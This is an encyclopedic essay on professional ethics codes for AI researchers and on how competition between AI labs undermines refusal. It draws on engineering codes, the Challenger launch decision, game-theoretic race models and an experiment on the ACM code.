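# Professional ethics codes for AI researchers and competition between AI labs

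## What a professional code is and who could hold AI researchers to it

A code of professional ethics is a set of rules of conduct that an occupation adopts for its own members, whoever employs them. The British and American medical associations drafted their first codes in the nineteenth century, as Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai recount in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), and societies of engineers and computing specialists later wrote their own. These codes generally place public safety above an employer's wishes. AI research has developed mostly outside that tradition. The people who build the most capable AI models work for a handful of companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to release stronger models first. It is an open question whether a code could bind these people, or protect one who refuses a task, while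 that competition continues.

### What makes an occupation a profession

Paula Boddington, a philosopher who has worked on codes of ethics for AI, notes on a 2016 page of her University of Oxford project that professionals have expertise and resources that their clients and the public lack. A patient, for example, is poorly placed to judge whether a drug will cure or kill. Professional codes are meant to reduce this imbalance of power. Members promise to stay competent, deal honestly with clients and avoid harm, and many codes include a procedure for reporting those who break the promise.

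Expertise alone does not make a profession. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes medicine as the model, which also has a common goal, a high standard of care, legal accountability, and organisations of practitioners that govern the field and license people to work in it. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues observed in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that associations have historically used codes to establish their status as a profession and convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. Boddington warns that a code with this function can become window dressing.

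AI research clearly has the gap in expertise, but it lacks the licence and the self-governing body. It is less clear whether it also lacks a common goal, and whether that matters. *On the Efficiency of Ethics* contrasts medicine, which aims at health, with an AI industry whose goals follow market demand. But lawyers pursue any lawful goal their clients have, and engineers build what firms order, yet both occupations have licences and enforceable rules. A shared purpose probably makes a code easier to write, but an occupation can have a code without it.

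### Codes, company principles, licences and the law

Discussions of "AI ethics codes" often confuse four things. A professional code applies to the members of an occupation wherever they work. Company principles, such as Google's AI Principles of 2018, belong to one firm, which can change or drop them. A licence is legal permission to practise, which a board can withdraw for misconduct. The law binds everyone, and courts and regulators enforce it.

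Licensing boards also have conduct codes, which can be worded much like an association's but have a different legal effect. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Standards of Professional Conduct* bind every engineer who holds the state's licence. Under California's *Code of Professional Conduct*, as published by Justia, the board can discipline a licensed engineer for a violation. When NCARB, the national council of US architects' licensing boards, wrote its model rules in the 1970s, it decided that rules a board uses to discipline people should be mandatory and should leave out the aspirations that often appear in the codes of professional associations.

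### What the codes require

Five association codes bear most directly on people who build AI. The Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a membership society for computing, adopted its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in June 2018 (ACM 2018). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, adapted the ACM's text and adopted the result in January 2019. The two texts are the same on harm, risk and the choice of assignments, except that the AAAI's uses "AI professional" in place of "computing professional". The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a short code of its own. Its Computer Society also has a joint code with the ACM, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which dates from 1999. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) last revised its code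 for American engineers in July 2019.

All five codes put the public first. IEEE members and NSPE engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and for the ACM and AAAI the public good is "the paramount consideration". The software engineering code is more concrete, requiring engineers to moderate their own interests and those of their employer, client and users with the public good. They may approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. These rules would not settle a serious disagreement inside a lab. One researcher may expect a new model to speed up medicine while a colleague thinks it too dangerous to train, and both can appeal to the same clause.

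The codes are more definite about reporting danger. Under the NSPE rule, engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Software engineers must disclose any actual or potential danger that they reasonably connect with the software, and IEEE members must promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public. The ACM and AAAI codes require members to report signs of risk. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after a careful assessment, because misguided reports also do harm. None of the codes names the appropriate authority for an AI model, which is usually harder to identify than the authority for a bridge because it depends on the country and the kind of danger.

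The ACM and AAAI texts also require professionals to take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data and underlie current AI. If professionals cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently while it is in use, "or it should not be deployed". Read strictly, this rule is demanding for any lab that releases a model before understanding what the model can do.

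The codes give less space to refusing work, and the IEEE code has no clause on it. The ACM code's plainest statement comes at the end of principle 2.6, under a heading about competence, where members deciding whether to take on work are told to treat their own ethical judgment as "the final guide". Principle 2.9, on security, adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system. Neither principle prevents an employer from dismissing the person who declines or giving the task to someone else. The NSPE code goes further. Engineers must not complete, sign or seal plans that don't meet applicable engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This works where settled standards exist and the project needs an engineer's seal, but a lab doesn't need a seal to train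 a model.

Only the software engineering code addresses the matter through the duties of managers, who must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. This comes close to a right to refuse, meaning protection from dismissal or other penalty for declining a task on ethical or safety grounds, but it depends on the manager's willingness to honour it.

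These codes also require loyalty. The NSPE code requires engineers to serve each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees" and to keep its information confidential unless the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure. Software engineers must act in their employer's best interests as far as the public interest allows. The ACM and AAAI codes let members disclose confidential information if it is evidence of a violation of the law, the organisation's own regulations or the code, but only to the appropriate authorities. So an ACM member who found that a lab had breached its own safety policy could probably report it to a regulator without breaking the code, though giving the story to a newspaper would be much harder to defend. The member's employment contract, however, contains no such exception unless the employer or the law has put one there.

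### Who judges a breach

The ACM and AAAI codes address everyone in the field, including students and anyone who uses the technology "in an impactful way", and the software engineering code addresses anyone who claims or aspires to be a software engineer. Far fewer people can be disciplined. The ACM says its Committee on Professional Ethics adjudicates complaints, and a copy of the ACM procedures archived in 2022 sets out the steps. A complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file. The committee's chair screens the complaint, and staff or committee members make a preliminary inquiry. If the chair then recommends a remedy and the accused member disputes it, the case goes to a hearing before the ACM Council or, if the member agrees, a panel of three. If the full Council hears the case, three-fourths of all its members must agree that a violation more likely than not occurred.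 Penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM journals, to expulsion. A separate ACM committee now hears appeals.

The chair and the ACM's chief executive may also decline any complaint at their sole discretion. The procedures give as examples disputes in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest" and disputes already before a court or a government investigator. Almost any serious complaint about work inside an AI lab would fit one of those descriptions. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the 1992 revision made education and guidance, rather than monitoring members, the code's main function. The hearings are confidential, and Communications of the ACM has reported the argument that so central a body should disclose more of its findings.

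Under the bylaws of the IEEE (2022), a hearing board needs a two-thirds vote to find misconduct, and the Board of Directors needs two-thirds to uphold the finding. The directors may reduce the penalty that the hearing board recommends but may not increase it, and the most severe penalty is again expulsion. A New York appeals court, in a decision on FindLaw, held that the IEEE had properly applied its bylaws in one such case. A more unusual bylaw allows the IEEE to support engineers and scientists whose adherence to its code puts their livelihood at risk. It may publish findings in their favour or take part in a lawsuit as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers the judges an opinion. This support is optional, and the directors decide whether to give it.

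| Code or licence | Who is subject to discipline | Who judges a breach | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | ACM members | Ethics committee chair, then Council or a panel | Expulsion |
| AAAI code | AAAI members | Executive Council or its committee | Expulsion |
| ACM/IEEE-CS software engineering code | Nobody under the code itself | Nobody named | None named |
| IEEE code | IEEE members | Hearing board, then Board of Directors | Expulsion |
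| NSPE code | NSPE members | The society | Loss of membership |
| Medicine | Licensed doctors | Medical board | Loss of licence |
| Law | Licensed lawyers | Court or bar authority | Disbarment |
| Licensed engineering (US) | Licensed engineers | State board | Loss of licence |

The two groups differ in the last column. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt pointed out that, without a licensing system, expulsion from the ACM or IEEE has no effect on a person's ability to practise. A struck-off doctor has to stop treating patients, but an expelled ACM member can keep doing the same work. A researcher who never joined has no membership to lose.

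Even a licensing system can leave out people who work in industry, as happens in engineering. California's *Business and Professions Code section 6747* exempts manufacturers, "research and development" companies and other industrial corporations from the state's engineering licence rules when the work concerns their own products, except in civil engineering. The exemption also covers their employees, consultants and contract staff. The engineering society NSPE calls for an end to such exemptions in *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement revised in 2023. In a separate account of the problem, it acknowledges that employers do not encourage the vast majority of engineers in industry and manufacturing to seek a licence. NCEES, the council that runs the US engineering examinations, first offered a licensing examination for software engineers in 2013 and later announced that the April 2019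 sitting would be the last. Only 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings by the time of the announcement, because software engineers had no legal need for the licence.

### Could AI have a code of its own?

Boddington sees two obstacles. The first, which she explains on another page of her project at the University of Oxford, is that AI is so diverse a field that it may have no corresponding professional body. Many AI researchers belong to the IEEE, but many belong to no professional body, and general statements of principle do little to constrain people who choose to ignore them. The second, reported by Davey (2017) in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, is that professional codes assume an adequate level of control over one's products. Unlike an engineer whose building collapses, a machine learning researcher can often claim surprise with some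 justification, because even the developers may not know how a system reached its decision.

The lack of a professional body seems a more serious problem than researchers' lack of control. A code can account for lack of control by changing what it demands. Boddington herself suggests that researchers who cannot guarantee control can at least be open about what they know, what they do not know and what the risks are, and the ACM's rule on unpredictable systems already takes a similar approach. But better wording cannot create an institution able to apply the rule to people who have not joined it.

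Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, made the best-known call for a code of responsible conduct in a Stanford HAI interview, *Rob Reich* (2022). He compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager", newly aware of its powers and not yet able to govern them. His model was how biomedical researchers handled the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring researchers and their societies together, and they adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a scientist later edited embryos anyway, Reich recalled, conference organizers disinvited him, journals would not publish him and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist whom the field had shunned for building a harmful model.

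He also argued that one company's principles leave society no better off unless they become norms for all responsible researchers, wherever they work, because bad practice will otherwise happen elsewhere. He wanted prominent AI scientists to speak up for a shared code and institutions to support it, including outside auditors and something like the review boards that approve research on human subjects.

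The comparison with CRISPR makes professional norms look a little more effective than they are, because it was the state that imposed the prison sentence. Exclusion from journals and conferences also hurts a university biologist, whose career depends on them, far more than it would hurt an engineer whose work never leaves the company. A company researcher may care very little what the wider field thinks of them, so Reich's call for outside institutions is the stronger half of his proposal.

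Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai propose medicine as the template for an AI code, arguing that AI could affect society at least as much as medicine does. Mittelstadt thought strong professional accountability unlikely in the near term, because AI development is not a unified profession with a long history and harmonised aims. The two positions are compatible, because AI's potential effect on society is a reason to want a profession even if, for the reasons Mittelstadt gives, building one is likely to be slow.

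### The researcher in the lab, and the race

An AI researcher at a leading lab in 2026 doesn't need a licence or membership in a professional association. Confidentiality agreements cover the work, and much of what an outside colleague would need to know to judge it is a trade secret. Labs commonly pay part of a salary in shares, so a researcher's savings grow with the company's value, and leaving early can mean giving up some of those shares. Employment in most of the United States is at will, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws protect some workers who report wrongdoing or danger, but they may not protect someone who only refuses to do the work. Few companies can afford the computing power for frontier research, so a researcher who leaves one lab on principle has only a few others to go to, and those are likely to be doing much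 the same work.

AI labs are also racing each other. Each gains by being first and can lose its lead by spending time on caution. The lab with the strongest model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys the computing power for the next model, and it has an easier time hiring. Because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, a small lead might also grow. Some people in the labs add a moral reason, which is that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it is better for a careful developer to do so before a careless one. The advantage of being first may be smaller than all this suggests, since followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's mistakes, but labs that believe the advantage is large will race anyway. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai call the developers' position a social dilemma, in which each party does best for itself by making a choice that leaves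 everyone worse off when all of them make it.

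## How a shared code helps people refuse, and how rivalry between firms undoes it

Luegenbiehl and Davis argued in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992), a teaching text for engineers, that a professional code can get individuals out of this kind of dilemma. Michael Davis, a philosopher, later developed the theory in a book. He treated a code as a convention between professionals in which each puts the public first on the understanding that the others will too, so that nobody who does the right thing loses out to a colleague who doesn't.

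### Robert Lund and the Challenger launch

Davis's main example is the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. In January 1986 Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets. His engineers had unanimously recommended against launching the next morning because the temperature would be close to freezing and they worried about the O-rings that sealed the booster segments. The rings had eroded on earlier flights, the erosion had been worst after the coldest lift-off, and Thiokol had almost no test data from below 40°F.

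Lund agreed with his engineers and told his boss, Jerald Mason, who informed the Space Center. Officials there wanted to launch, but not without Thiokol's approval, so they urged Mason to reconsider. Mason decided that the rings should hold. When Lund repeated his objections, Mason apparently told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", according to Davis's account, which the textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* reprints. Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

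Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine engineering without a code to show what one could do for someone in Lund's position. The daily work would be much the same, but sometimes an employer would ask for something profitable and dangerous. An engineer could object only as a private person. The employer could treat the objection as a personal failing, like a tendency to make errors, and bring in another engineer who would do the work. If engineers generally follow a code that puts safety first, objecting becomes part of the job. The employer then has little reason to expect the next engineer to agree, and an engineer who refuses can reasonably hope for colleagues' help.

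This theory also explains why the early engineering codes spent a lot of space on how engineers should treat one another. If a code were mainly an offer to society in exchange for high pay and prestige, those rules would be hard to explain, because the public has little interest in them.

Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that fairness requires engineers to follow their code even when doing so goes against their own interests. Their argument doesn't depend on a promise, which Lund may never have made. Lund benefited from a practice that lets engineers say no. He departed from it to protect his job and his company, and almost every engineer under pressure has similar reasons. If all of them used the same excuse, the practice would be destroyed.

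The paper acknowledges that its argument works only if engineers generally follow the code, whether or not they have read it. If they don't, Lund has only his private judgment to rely on. The paper takes the unanimous recommendation of Lund's engineers as evidence that engineers do follow it, but one meeting is weak evidence, and the practice broke down the same evening.

In a review of Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, published under the same title, Byrne (2000) found a basic flaw in Davis's argument. Davis makes codes essential to a profession, yet devotes as much attention to their ineffectiveness and concedes that engineering societies generally do not enforce them. The objection is serious, but a convention can hold without enforcement if people want to follow it as long as others do. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road mainly because other drivers do, and would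 go on doing so with very few police. Whether engineers or AI researchers are in that position depends on their incentives.

Byrne also objected that a professional has moral responsibilities beyond those in any code. That seems right. An AI researcher without a professional code can still have good reasons to refuse a task, but has less protection when giving them.

Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine Lund's boss warning him that if Thiokol blocks the launch, the Space Center will look for a more agreeable supplier. Nobody is on record as saying this to Lund, but the fear was reasonable. Thiokol had won the shuttle contract by underbidding its competitors and had earned $150 million from it. A code that bound only Thiokol's engineers would protect Lund from his colleagues, but a rival company could still take the contract.

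### The developer's dilemma and the firm's

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai describe both levels of the problem in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*. In their example, developers working on a hiring tool discover that it discriminates against minorities. Correcting this may make the product perform worse. If they complain, managers may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would do best if all developers refused such work, but each one who refuses risks losing their job, so they keep working on it.

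Companies face a similar choice. A company that pays for careful development when its competitors don't may fall behind them, although Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai grant that care can sometimes be a selling point. They argue for solving the developers' dilemma first, which would remove the companies' dilemma because no company can get ahead by doing unethical work if none can find people willing to do it. They propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- and high-risk AI systems, and they acknowledge that its effect is uncertain.

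A small game shows what this claim depends on. Two firms, A and B, each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast gets A 1 more in either case, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

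Now suppose AI developers have a code and refuse rushed work. A firm that wants to go fast must pay more to recruit, wait longer for results, or use people who may lose their licences. These disadvantages act as a penalty on going fast. With a penalty of 2, a fast firm earns 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while a careful firm still earns 3 and 0, so both firms become careful. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because a firm gains only 1 by going fast. With a penalty of one half, both firms still go fast and each one's payoff falls to 0.5, so a weak code can leave firms worse off without making anyone safer.

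The outcome is different if the penalty applies only to firm A. A is now careful, B still does best by going fast, and the payoffs are 0 for A and 4 for B. The code has solved the dilemma of A's developers, who can refuse without fearing that a colleague will do the work instead, but it has left their employer worse off than in the original race. A's owners then have a strong reason to get rid of the code or to move the work to people who aren't bound by it.

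Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai are therefore right about a code that covers everyone, and a licence backed by law might come close to that within one country. But even if some developers refuse, a company may still find others, because it needs only enough capable people to staff a project and can look for them abroad. Their example of a hiring tool is also easier to deal with than a race between labs. A developer can see that the tool discriminates and refuse to finish it, whereas someone who makes a training run a week shorter may be doing nothing wrong in itself, even if the labs together are moving too fast. To slow the race, a code would have to name particular acts that people could refuse, such as releasing a model before it has passed an agreed test.

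A much more detailed model produces a similar result for restraint by one firm. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main scenario, the racing labs pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. When only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down partly, and the risk falls much less.

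The 75% is an assumption that Gan borrowed from a published scenario, so none of these figures is a forecast, and they are more useful for comparing rules. Forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the share in the main scenario, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because each lab still gains as much from speed. If that is roughly right, a code that demanded more safety work without limiting speed would leave most of the danger in place.

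### When it is enough to know what others will do

A code can do more if the payoffs are different. Suppose two careful firms get 4 each, and a firm that goes fast alone now gets only 3, perhaps because an accident would ruin it along with everyone else.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. It is therefore stable for both to be careful or for both to go fast, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* to A and going fast is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. So A is careful when *p* is above one half. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after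 a hare.

In a Stag Hunt, a code can work without penalties. If both firms know that their staff accept the same rules, each has a reason to put *p* above one half, and self-interest is then enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, trust makes no difference when the firms meet only once, because going fast is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

Davis's theory of professional codes fits the Stag Hunt best. The theory works for engineers who want to refuse dangerous work but don't because a colleague might take it. An engineer who would happily take the job and the promotion while everyone else refused needs a stronger reason to refuse, such as the possible loss of a licence. AI labs probably employ both kinds of people.

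Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

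The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less consistent and depended on how they set up the statistics. Unsafe players in this game endangered only themselves, unlike a lab that risks a public disaster. Still, players' responses to each other suggest that if one side credibly committed to being careful, it could affect the other.

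### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a sliding scale instead of a choice between careful and fast. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

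A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for an equilibrium, a state in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε*:

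- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The cost is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. The safety level falls with more teams or more enmity and rises when skill matters more. The following table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

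| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five increases the danger in every case in the table. Doubling the enmity does the same, except when there are two teams that know nothing about capability, which stay completely safe. Knowing about capability also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

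However, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer if everyone knows all the capabilities than if each team knows only its own. The race is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, but no policy could plausibly keep labs ignorant of their own abilities.

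Each team in this model is a single decision-maker with no staff who might refuse, but a code could still change two of the model's quantities. It could set a minimum for *s*, which would work like the penalty in the first game and would have to bind every team. It could also lower *e*, the enmity between teams, if researchers who share a profession and sometimes change employers came to care less about which lab wins. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects for the same purpose. How far a shared profession would reduce enmity between companies is a guess, because investors and executives also influence it.

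The finding about knowledge depends heavily on timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

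The outcome in that model depends on how dangerous racing is to the firms. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as a single disaster rate and compare it with two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With invented annual rates of 0.10 for *α* and 0.06 for *β*, and with *g* set to one half, the firms race when the disaster rate is below 2% a year. Between 2% and 5%, they may race or may both keep pace with safety research, as in the Stag Hunt. Above 5%, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

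These firms count only their own lost profits, so they keep racing when a danger is terrible for the public but modest for shareholders. A code that made decision-makers give more weight to the public would help to stop them from racing in such cases.

Secrecy makes restraint harder for these firms. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. An outside evaluator working inside the labs would shorten the time a firm could stay hidden. Openness helps here because a firm has less reason to cheat if it knows its rival will soon notice and race in response. Armstrong and colleagues model a one-off race, in which the rival has no later chance to respond. Labs that release a new model every few months seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a final sprint towards a decisive breakthrough would look more like the one-off race.

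### When labs can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, put the two small games into a general form. Let *p* be the probability that a rival will develop responsibly. A lab gets *a* if both are responsible and *b* if it alone is, *c* if it alone is irresponsible and *d* if both are. Responsible development is then the better choice when

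*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (higher *p*), gain more from shared care (higher *a*), lose less if a rival cheats (higher *b*), gain less by cheating (lower *c*), and expect a worse outcome if everyone cheats (lower *d*). A penalty on going fast lowers *c* and *d*. A code that only lets people know what to expect raises *p*, which is enough by itself in a Stag Hunt but never in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeated dealings also make cooperation more likely, because a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later.

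Askell and colleagues suggest four ways for labs to improve their chances of cooperating on safety. Labs can correct false beliefs about each other's interests, work together on safety research, open more of their work to oversight, and support rewards or punishments for meeting safety standards. Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

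Industries have tried regulating themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemicals industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful sanctions. This fits the first game, in which promises without penalties fail. But two industries are too few to prove the point, and nuclear operators do not race to develop new technology as AI labs do.

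The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If labs overestimate that advantage, they also overestimate *c*, and correcting the error would help as much as a penalty of the same size.

### Replaceability

Lund was very hard to replace on the night before the launch. Another Thiokol vice-president was ready to sign the approval, but only if Lund agreed, and the Space Center would not launch without Thiokol's approval. If Lund had kept refusing, the launch would almost certainly have been delayed. Mason might eventually have found a more compliant head of engineering, but he was very unlikely to find one by the next morning.

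The developer of the hiring tool is in a weaker position, because the company can find someone else before the product ships. Even if the company gives up, a competitor may build the same thing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a colleague takes over the refused task and, failing that, a 90% chance that a rival firm does equivalent work. One person's refusal then has a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1) of preventing the work. If every developer in the firm follows a code and refuses, the chance rises to 10%. It can go much higher only if developers at the rival firms refuse as well. These percentages are invented, but they show why a code inside one company achieves little when its competitors can do the same work.

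This calculation is incomplete because a replacement may be slower or less skilled, and in a field with few experts the delay can be long. Several people who refuse together are also harder to replace than one. A regulator, or a colleague who had been silently worried, may also learn from a refusal that something is wrong. In a Stag Hunt that information can matter more than the lost labour, since it may persuade others that they would not be refusing alone. Gan's model has a similar effect between firms, in that rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does, although Gan notes that other assumptions about the prize could remove it.

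Refusing can also make matters worse if the most careful person on a team leaves and a less careful one takes over. Some people stay at AI labs because of this risk, and the staff who resigned from labs in 2026 had to weigh it too. It is a better reason to stay for someone who can change decisions, as Lund could, than for someone who only carries them out.

It is also a reason almost anyone can give, like Lund's concern for his company. In the example, 80% of colleagues would agree to do the work, some only because they assume somebody else would do it anyway. A code that people believed in would lower that percentage, making the same refusal more likely to stop the project.

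## Whether codes change behaviour: the ACM code and studies inside firms

A shared code makes it easier to refuse only if it changes what people do when an employer asks for something wrong. Researchers tested whether the ACM's code of ethics does this and found no effect, but the test was small and left out most of what makes refusing hard.

### The ACM experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would act in 11 situations. Most of the situations came from ethics questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and the rest came from an older study of business students. The researchers preferred dilemmas that had divided pilot participants, because a code can't improve a decision that everyone already gets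 right.

Two of the scenarios resembled recent scandals. In one, a developer could take company data home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done before joining Uber. In the other, a developer could write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen had done to hide how much its diesel cars polluted.

Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 29 students and 49 professionals to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. In each situation, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The table shows how many chose the more doubtful action in the two scenarios that resembled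 scandals.

| Action | Participants | With the ACM code | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take company data home | Students | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 |
| Take company data home | Professionals | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| Write test-evading software | Students | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 |
| Write test-evading software | Professionals | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the test-evading software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code.

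For each scenario, McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. With many such tests, at least one is likely to show a difference by chance, so they also applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They found no significant difference in any scenario, for either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had probably not read the code did not change this result.

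The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 49 and 56 professionals, a difference would have to be about 27 percentage points for even a single uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the students, it would have to be about 35 points. The widest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code chose the first option, against 50% of those without it. That difference would be significant on its own (the counts give a *p*-value of about 0.02), but after correcting for 11 scenarios, the strongest result needs a *p*-value of about 0.005 or lower.

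The comparison group had also read a sentence about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general appeal. The code might have a larger effect in a company that never mentions ethics. Participants spent only a short time with the code, and the researchers did not monitor whether the professionals read it. McNamara and colleagues note that they measured what people said they would do, and that real decisions usually offer more than two choices.

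Nobody in the experiment had a manager insisting on an answer or a competitor about to release the same product. Such pressure might outweigh any benefit of a code, but it might also be what makes a code useful, as in Davis's account of Robert Lund. A person who fills in a questionnaire alone learns little about whether colleagues would support a refusal. So the result is evidence against the idea that reading a code improves people's judgment, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a code that a whole workforce has accepted.

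When the researchers asked afterwards whether any scenario had resembled a news story, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. Unexpectedly, none of these students had chosen to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention the scandal, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from the consequences of notorious decisions than from a list of principles. Anandayuvaraj (2022), reviewing the paper, noted that this sample was small. Students who follow such news may also have already been more careful.

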